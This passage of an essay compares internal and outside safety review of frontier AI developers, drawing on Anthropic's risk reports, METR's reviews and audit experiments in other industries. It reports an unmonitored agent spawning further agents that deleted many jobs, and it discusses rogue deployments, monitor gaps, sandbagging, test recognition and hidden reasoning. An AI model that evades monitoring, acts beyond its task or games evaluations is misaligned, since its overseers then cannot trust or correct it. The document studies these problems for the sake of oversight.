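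The cause was a setting intended for internal use, which switched off the blocking. It also switched off the logging of suspicious traffic, so nobody received a warning.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 5 model search the stored transcripts for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger. This conclusion is plausible, but it is a self-assessment made with the company's own model and staff.

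Anthropic deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing failure and for changing its February rating of the biological risk from "very low" to "low". It also acknowledged "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It is less clear how Anthropic discovered the gap. In April 2026, the month the gap closed, an outsider told Anthropic about a different security failure on the same platforms, where contractors had obtained unauthorised access to several models. That tip may have led Anthropic to look more closely.

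The gap was still open when Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026. Anthropic's experts had drafted the report, and the company had also produced an internal review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* includes a draft of that review in its evidence. The published report did not address the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Internal auditors might have caught the omission with a routine check, by listing every source of traffic and asking for proof that the classifiers ran on each one. METR was examining the section on automated research, so its work on the February report does not show whether an outside assessor would have done better.

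### Searches prompted from outside, and objections inside

A second Anthropic case shows how an outside review can improve an internal one. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. According to thezvi, events at OpenAI had prompted the search. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, but its search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January. Staff noticed the missing transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. METR's request gave Anthropic's staff a reason to recheck work they had considered finished, though METR did not find the fourth incident itself.

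Internal reviewers do raise objections, and Anthropic has published some of them. It released its pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) with reviews by its internal Stress-Testing team and by METR. The pilot report does not endorse every concern in the two reviews. Anthropic wrote that more discussion could have resolved some disagreements, but it chose to publish rather than wait for consensus. Under ISO 26262, an assessor could have withheld acceptance until the company corrected the problems. Anthropic did not need the pilot report to justify a release under its policy, so the disagreement had no immediate consequence for safety.

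In August 2026 Anthropic used its own AI model, Mythos 5, as an internal critic of a section of its draft risk report. It gave the model access to internal documents, messages and code, and asked whether the section misrepresented or left out anything. The 24-minute review found the section largely faithful but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticism fair but published the report without fully addressing it, citing a lack of time. The review acknowledged at the start that the model had a conflict of interest, because it was judging its own developer's assessment of models like itself.

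The same review disclosed that senior people had disagreed over whether to raise Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned models. Anthropic raised it from "very low" to "low", even though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. An internal process can therefore reach a conclusion less convenient for the company than its formal analysis would allow.

Some employees with safety concerns leave instead of arguing internally. The broadcaster WDBO reported in September 2026 that an Anthropic researcher was resigning over concerns that the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly. A resignation shows that an insider lost confidence, but not that their concerns were correct. Employees who are satisfied with the safety process also have no reason to announce it.

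### The case for insiders, and what outsiders cannot check

The best argument for internal oversight is that insiders can see problems in time to prevent them. They work beside the people who choose the training data and configure the test environments, and can read the code and internal messages. When Anthropic learned of the contractors' unauthorised access in April, it contained the problem within 90 minutes. An outside reviewer who has 30 days to comment on a finished report has no such opportunity.

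This argument favours spreading safety specialists through the company, which conflicts with the separation that IEC and ISO require. When OpenAI divided up its Preparedness team, The Next Web similarly observed that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed away. A specialist inside a product team may get a fault corrected the same afternoon, but the team's manager may also decide that specialist's promotion. The three lines model addresses this conflict by having both specialists close to the work and auditors who report to the board.

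Full access is also less valuable if the developer does not monitor what its models do. According to the security blogger, one of Anthropic's two main monitors covered only 0.2 percent of some internal traffic in which models used tools. In one incident, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs disappeared. It believes the deletion was a mistake, but it has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

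Outsiders cannot tell a company with few failures from one that finds or publishes few. thezvi considers the August report moderately good news only on the assumption that Anthropic has not silently left out the worst, and he thinks the Trust should request an outside review next time. Anthropic is known to have redacted an entire incident that the reviewing model rated among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models are aligned. The model wrote that Anthropic could have published a more abstract version.

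Anthropic's main internal safeguard against misleading redactions is that many employees can compare the public report with the original. In July 2026 it limited access to the complete text, previously open to all staff with regular clearance, to a group of at least 200 people. The rest still receive a version with minimal redactions. Employees who object can use internal reporting channels, but the public cannot know how many have done so. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic for details of any whistleblowing by employees about the report or the documents on which it relied.

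## Experiments and past cases on who chooses and pays the assessor

An AI developer that hires an outside assessor gives up some control over the judgement, but it usually still chooses and pays the assessor. Companies in many older industries hire their auditors this way, and researchers have measured how it affects what the auditors report. The best evidence comes from India, where economists changed who chose and paid the auditors for about half the factories in a large sample and had other experts check the auditors' figures.

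### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India. Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator.

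The scheme's rules were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm for inaccurate reports. But a plant could shop around for a lenient auditor, and a reputation for leniency brought an audit firm more work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the required samples.

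The study covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery placed 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones.

| | Ordinary system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Independent technical staff, who repeated 20 percent of them |
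| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher or lower pay, from the second year |

The technical staff came from engineering colleges that never audited this class of plant. They arrived unannounced, usually about 10 days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

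Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that they might. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. The auditors had reported readings just below the limit, which look compliant without seeming too good, at 73 percent of the plants, while the colleges found such readings at only 19 percent. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

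The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, but some remained, as auditors still reported suspiciously many dust readings just below the limit. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These same firms reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at those under the old ones. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues attribute the fall to fear of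 the regulator, which reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations and had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. More honest reports might have reduced pollution much less if nobody had acted on them.

### Why nobody can single out the payer

Random assignment of auditors, payment from a common pool and repeat measurements all began together, so the experiment gives no separate estimate of their effects. The auditors' fee also nearly doubled when the payer changed, so the effect of who paid can't be separated from the effect of how much they paid.

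The bonus for accuracy is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. The timing suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. But the bonus was not randomly assigned, and something else that changed for those plants at the turn of the year could also explain the jump. The evidence that repeat measurements improved accuracy is weaker. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked at a plant under the old rules became more accurate at other such plants.

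Duflo and colleagues expected the changes to depend on one another. Paying auditors from a central pool does little if the plant can still pick a lenient one. An auditor assigned at random can still take a side payment if nobody checks the readings, and checks are a weak deterrent if lenient auditors still win the next contract. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for the whole package, but much weaker evidence for a reform that changes only the source of the money, such as a common fund for AI assessors.

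### Bias among people paid to be accurate

The Gujarat auditors must often have known that their figures were false. A different problem arises if assessors sincerely come to believe what suits the client. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments that tested for this.

In the first, 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half read that they worked for an outsider considering investing in it. The first group approved the company's accounts 29 percent of the time and the second group 21 percent. No money depended on their answers. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had recently joined from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and they had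 just signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias". The difference was statistically significant, but not by a wide margin, and the auditors' own valuations showed only a weak tendency in the same direction.

The second experiment put 112 members of the public in groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each side. The agents first advised their own side on the price, then privately gave the experimenter a valuation. They received a $3 bonus if this valuation was within $3 million of the one set by a panel of professors, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuation by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the panel's figure.

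Moore and colleagues also varied the agents' financial incentives. Some received a fixed fee, some received a share of their client's gain, and some could hope for future business from the client. The private valuations did not differ significantly between the groups. In a third experiment, all agents received a fixed fee and some never met their client, yet the sellers' agents still gave higher private valuations than the buyers' agents.

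These results suggest that a flat fee does not make an assessor impartial, because taking a side can be enough to distort judgement. However, the second experiment had only 56 agents, so an effect of pay could easily have gone undetected. The agents had also started out as advocates, which an assessor should never do. The closest parallel in AI is a consultant who helps a developer write its safety argument and later judges whether it is sound.

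The bonus for accuracy appears to have worked in Gujarat but did not remove the bias in the laboratory. The difference in tasks may explain this. An auditor who invents readings can start taking real ones once honesty pays better, whereas an agent who believes a biased valuation sees no error to correct. The laboratory bonus was also small, and it may still have reduced the bias somewhat, since Moore and colleagues had no comparison group without it.

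### Who paid for 16,795 factory audits

Large clothing, electronics and toy brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories use child labour, block fire exits or underpay workers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 such audits, which one auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The company visited every factory at least twice, so the researchers could compare audits of the same factory under different conditions.

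Auditors recorded 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its sales agent paid than when the brand paid, about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. They also recorded 4 percent fewer violations when someone on the team had audited that factory before, which supports rotating individual auditors.

Training also mattered. Audit teams whose best-trained member had taken seven more of the company's courses found about one more violation per audit, a larger difference than the one associated with who paid for the audit. Even a well-paid, independent assessor can miss problems without the training to find them.

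Short and colleagues did not randomly assign who paid for each audit. According to the auditing company, the brand usually decided this, and did so without regard to the factory's record. If that is right, the comparison is reasonably fair. But the researchers had no repeat measurements, so they could count the violations auditors recorded but could not tell how many existed. Some of the gap may reflect real improvements factories had made by the time they paid for an audit.

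The effect of payment looks far smaller here than the false reporting in Gujarat, although the two studies measured different things. One likely reason is that the brand normally decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid the bill could not easily turn to a more lenient firm. That would fit the view that who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays, but neither study tested the two separately.

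### The independent adviser on the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan after fuel came into contact with a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board were killed. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

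The Ministry of Defence's safety case for the Nimrod was finished about a year before the fire. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the work, a ministry team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. QinetiQ's customer was the ministry, so it did not depend on BAE for this contract or answer to BAE's managers.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", and that the fatal one was among them. At meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much was missing. QinetiQ could have discovered this from BAE's reports, but it signed off the work without reading any of them. It had never clarified its role, and it sent a poorly briefed employee to the most important meeting. The ministry team did not check the work properly either,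 and later rated the fire hazard as "tolerable".

BAE responded that the cause of the accident would never be finally determined, in a statement quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. QinetiQ promised to learn from the review. Haddon-Cave accepted some doubt about where the fuel came from, but none about what ignited it.

QinetiQ's failure can be explained without any of the usual conflicts of interest. Haddon-Cave put much of the blame on a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. An adviser who shares that belief sees little reason to read hundreds of pages about hazards. The ministry also failed to appoint a proper safety adviser to audit the work, so nobody checked whether QinetiQ did its job.

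Eight years later, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) criticised military safety cases more generally. Audits tended to examine process rather than substance, and outside consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote many of the documents. The engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in its safety case, and few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write such documents themselves, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. His argument for using insiders' knowledge applies to writing the case. For oversight, his review recommended an independent airworthiness authority.

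The Nimrod case shows that a reviewer can be separate from the manufacturer, have access to the relevant documents and still add almost nothing. But one disaster is not enough to estimate how often independent advisers fail, and investigators tend to study the cases that went wrong.

### When two assessors share an error

A second assessor is most useful if they notice what the first one missed. Suppose each assessor misses a hazard with probability *p*. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability *p* × *p*. If the misses have a correlation *r*, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide, the formula gains a second term:

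probability that both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

An event with probability *p* has variance *p* × (1 − *p*). Multiplying this variance by the correlation between the two misses gives the extra probability that both occur, compared with independent misses.

If two assessors each have a probability *p* = 0.2 of missing a hazard, the first misses an average of 200 out of 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both miss 0.04 of the total, or 40 hazards, so the second assessor catches 160 of the 200 that the first missed. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12 of the total, or 120 hazards, and the second assessor catches only 80 of the 200. With a correlation of 1, the second assessor catches none of them.

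A less capable assessor who takes a different approach can therefore be the better choice. One who misses half the hazards, but whose errors are unrelated to the first assessor's, would leave 100 of the 1,000 undetected. The more capable assessor, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, would leave 120.

QinetiQ's errors on the Nimrod almost perfectly matched BAE's because QinetiQ relied on BAE's word. Two aviation software engineers likewise make the same errors when they work from the same mistaken requirement. Independent management and separate pay do not prevent such errors, which come from shared documents, methods, training and assumptions.

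An outside assessor of an AI model who reuses the developer's tests runs the same risk. Suppose a developer asks its model 300 questions about handling viruses, and the model scores low only because the prompts are poor. An outsider who runs the same questions with the same prompts will get the same low score. Repeating the test can expose a false or miscalculated result, but it can't show that the model is more capable than the test indicated. Another outsider might write new questions, train the model further to bring out abilities the first test missed, or ask a biologist to work with it for a week. Brundage and colleagues demand that auditors define their own measures, which is partly a way of lowering *r*.

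A developer's test and an outsider's test can differ and still share an error. If a model recognised both as tests and behaved unusually well in each, the results would agree but mislead. The Gujarat audits had a similar weakness. Plants knew in advance when auditors would visit and could run their cleaning equipment on those days, so the colleges did not announce their visits.

### Measuring the truth about an AI model

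Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. The main obstacle to applying them to AI is that their method depends on checking assessments afterwards. A technician can put a probe into the same chimney 10 days later, but there is no such check on a developer's claim that its model would not help a novice make a biological weapon. If no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, or perhaps nobody tried. An attack would come too late to improve the assessment. Without a later measurement, nobody can pay assessors for accuracy or remove the inaccurate ones.

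Some claims about AI models can be checked much like a chimney reading. An inspector can check whether a developer ran the tests it lists, how many questions the model answered, or whether a classifier was on for all traffic. An unannounced check might have shortened the 11-month gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers. The Gujarat package could apply to such claims fairly directly, but the checks would have to follow quickly because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

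The laboratory results are the better guide to the wider judgement that a model is safe enough. Moore and colleagues chose cases where the rules left room for interpretation, and the standards for frontier AI leave far more. An assessor who wants to be hired again, or who identifies with the developer's staff, may resolve one doubtful point after another in the developer's favour. This is a more realistic worry than assessors inventing results, as the Gujarat auditors did, and there is no evidence here that AI assessors do that.

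Random assignment also needs enough assessors to choose from. The Gujarat researchers could draw on dozens of certified audit firms, but only a few organisations can currently assess a frontier model in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement as another way to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. These terms would limit what a developer could demand in exchange for the contract, but the developer would still choose the auditor.

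When the true answer can't be measured, assessors could be tested on a case where the fault was planted deliberately. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman for a contract in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A government or an auditors' association could do something similar for AI by planting a dangerous ability or disabling a safeguard in a test model and asking several assessors to examine it. Repeating this often enough would give estimates of *p*, how often each assessor misses a fault, and *r*, how often they miss the same ones. The estimates would hold only for faults that people know how to plant, and the next real failure might be of a kind that nobody had thought of.

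## What outside reviewers of frontier developers could see, say and change

Nobody can check the accuracy of frontier model assessors the way the Gujarat colleges checked pollution auditors, so the evidence on outside review consists mainly of individual cases. Several come from METR, which since October 2025 has published reviews of five Anthropic risk arguments, a study of four companies together and a long investigation inside Anthropic. METR usually states what it saw, what the company could remove and what it concluded.

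### October 2025: a checklist and one interview

In August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR the unredacted draft of its pilot report on sabotage risk. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in use.

METR could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It also received the Stress-Testing team's draft review, sample data from earlier tests and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 was below a danger threshold. It then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its own judgement would rest on. Two of them were that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly weaken its performance on tests of dangerous abilities, and that the model had never been seen to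 perform badly on purpose.

METR may not publish the answers. To check them, it asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person, whose account broadly matched the answers.

A single interview is a weak check. If a fifth of the relevant staff knew that an answer was wrong and would say so, one interviewee chosen at random would fail to reveal it 80 percent of the time, while the chance that 15 would all fail to reveal it is less than 4 percent. These figures assume random selection, but staff who respond to their employer's call for volunteers may be the ones most comfortable with its answers.

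METR achieved more with its written questions. Anthropic had answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for suspicious reasoning may learn to stop writing it down while still reasoning that way. When METR asked for details, Anthropic's staff, who already had full access, investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic then revised parts of its report.

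METR sorts its disagreements by severity. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but leaves the report's main conclusion standing, while a critical issue would probably overturn that conclusion. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists three and nine. Some of the published issues were new, so the exchange settled more than the 11 issues by which the total fell.

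Two of the three remaining significant issues were about whether Opus 4 could hide a bad motive, or recognise a test and behave well in it, without writing down any reasoning about the motive or the test. The third was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

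Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication but changed nothing. METR understood informally that the review was meant to protect confidential information, not to approve the conclusions. That understanding might not have held in a serious dispute. METR also had to take much on trust, including Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for each new model, which it could not directly verify.

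### Spring 2026: two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

For its next two reviews, METR published one document on the report as Anthropic first sent it and another on the revised version, with an appendix on the differences. It recommended that readers start with the first. Having both documents makes it easier to see what changed during a review.

The March review assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", although it found several supporting claims weak. It had noticed some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's own tests had missed, which suggested that there might be more. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This reasoning is sound, but nobody assessing a model before release can use it.

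In its May review, METR found Anthropic's argument about automated research inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because its own tests supported that conclusion, as did the lack of any public report that the model had automated a field of research.

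METR therefore accepted the conclusion but rejected the argument for it. A functional safety assessor is less free to do this, because poor evidence can lead to rejection even if the assessor suspects the system is safe. Under Anthropic's policy, an inadequate argument has no such consequence.

### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's reviews of Anthropic started from an argument that the company had written. METR chose its own question for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. The report examined whether AI agents working inside a developer could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission.

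Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its raw chain of thought, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR assessed the situation between 16 February and 16 March, whether or not a company was about to launch anything. It concluded that the AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' defences.

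METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

Two other terms favoured the companies. METR noted redactions in the public report only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Until a company had approved the use of its information, it could also withdraw without anyone disclosing that it had taken part. Four companies stayed, and readers cannot tell whether any others withdrew.

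METR also described how its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected the study. It set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Each choice is defensible, but together they prevent readers from telling which of the four companies is the most careless, which a regulator or a large customer would want to know.

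METR takes no cash from AI developers, but these pressures are much like those a fee creates. METR could lose access to the next model, much as an auditor in Gujarat could lose the next contract.

### October 2026: new terms, and a review under the old ones

Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment in September 2026 and signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access like an employee's.

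Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

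Anthropic can still require outside reviewers to redact some sensitive findings. It gives two reasons for keeping safety information from the public: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The first reason protects everyone, but the commercial one protects the company and is harder to limit, because almost any fact about how a frontier model became so capable would interest a competitor.

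Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Evaluators who work in its offices on its computers almost inevitably depend on it operationally to some degree. Access also does not guarantee a good evaluation. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter too, EconoTimes reported.

Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It pays Accenture, which gives the firm the usual auditor's motive to keep a client happy, although a firm of that size could easily survive losing one client. Accenture may also have a wider commercial interest, because it advises businesses on adopting AI and benefits from good relations with developers. METR takes no fee, but it cannot do this work without access that only a few companies can grant. Payment alone is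 therefore not enough to predict whether Accenture or METR would stand up better to Anthropic in a dispute.

OpenAI followed in November with its pilot assessments by METR and three other organisations. It had already worked with METR, whose *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Google and Meta had provided models and information for the four-company study, a smaller step than giving outsiders a desk and an employee's access.

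The new terms did not apply to a review that METR published five days after Anthropic's announcement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report from August and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

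The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker to them in examples withheld from the public version than it did in the public evidence.

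Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing this to be published. However, a company's veto limits what the public can infer even from the reviews it allows, because readers cannot know how many it has blocked, and a reviewer who knows about the veto may choose milder words.

### November 2026: a public verdict on redacted evidence

In its deepest investigation so far, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Between 12 August and 29 October, it put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay for the work but supplied free tokens, the units of text in which developers meter the use of their models. METR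 used them mostly to analyse the data.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. METR did see performance data for unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if other developers' models are included. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

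The benchmark figures alone would leave a careful reader unsure whether progress had doubled. METR had better evidence, but readers cannot see most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

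METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and freely shared its broadest conclusions about risk. But a right to redact any non-public information is much wider than the one Charnock and colleagues would accept.

Anthropic's redactions matter more because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement where another expert might have judged differently.

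The ambiguity also mattered for Anthropic's automated research threshold, which depends partly on whether the pace of progress has doubled. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in the private version of its August risk report than in the public one that the speed-up was still below a factor of 2. In the private version, the company put its central estimate just under 2 and considered it more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

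The public statement was defensible on Anthropic's own central estimate, but it left out how close the decision was. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out the omission.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who was not speaking for the whole organisation, went further and wrote that the models appeared to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. If they had, Anthropic's policy might have required an outside review of the August report, which remained voluntary because of the company's own judgement.

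In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but urged Congress to demand the full version. Congress has subpoena power, so it would not need Anthropic's consent to read it.

### The terms side by side

The seven questions give these answers for METR's main arrangements:

| | Review of October 2025 | Four-company study, spring 2026 | Review of 20 October 2026 | Assessment of November 2026 | Embedded team, from October 2026 |
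|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages the assessor? | METR | METR | METR | METR | METR |
| Who pays? | METR's donors | METR's donors | METR's donors | METR's donors; Anthropic gave free tokens | METR's donors |
| Who chose the assessor? | Anthropic | METR ran the study; each company chose to join | Anthropic | Anthropic agreed to admit METR | Anthropic |
| What may they see? | Unredacted report, written answers, some internal material, one interview | Top internal models and non-public information | The internal risk report only | Private report, internal data, about 15 interviews | Internal tools and systems, much like Anthropic's own risk team |
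| Who picks the methods? | METR, in response to Anthropic's argument | METR | METR, in response to Anthropic's argument | METR | METR, for its own assessments |
| Who controls publication? | Anthropic reviewed the text first | METR, but companies could withhold information or leave silently | Anthropic could veto or redact | METR, but Anthropic could redact non-public information | METR, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
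| Can they stop a release? | No | No | No | No | No |

The reviews differ most in access and control over publication. METR moved from commenting on one company's argument to gathering its own evidence, and Anthropic gave up its veto. But the review based on a single document was published in full, while the assessment with far more access was published without most of its best evidence. One reason is that this assessment concerned the speed of a company's research, which is among its most valuable secrets. Greater access also gives an evaluator more to redact, so it does not automatically leave the public better informed.

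### What the reviews changed, and what five agreements cannot settle

Anthropic revised its reports during the reviews of 2025 and spring 2026. Collecting transcripts for METR also led Anthropic to find the fourth of its cybersecurity incidents, which neither side had planned. Outside evaluators can also be the source of a failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that all four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and that a faulty configuration had connected those tests to the open internet.

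METR had no power to delay a release, and Anthropic had usually deployed the models before METR reported on them. The changes were to documents and searches, and it is hard to tell which Anthropic would have made anyway.

In all five reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments, METR agreed that the risk was low, even when it considered the evidence inadequate. This agreement could mean that the risk was in fact low, that METR gave the benefit of the doubt to a company it works with closely, or that both organisations overlooked the same danger. The reviews cannot establish which explanation is correct without a later measurement to check them against.

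The case reports also don't show how outside review would work at a less willing company. Anthropic invited most of this scrutiny and allowed METR to publish harsh conclusions. A developer with more to hide could refuse such scrutiny, or withdraw from a study like the spring one without the public learning of it. The reports show that outside reviewers can find errors and get a developer to correct them, but they can't show how many errors the reviewers miss.

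### The dispute over METR's independence

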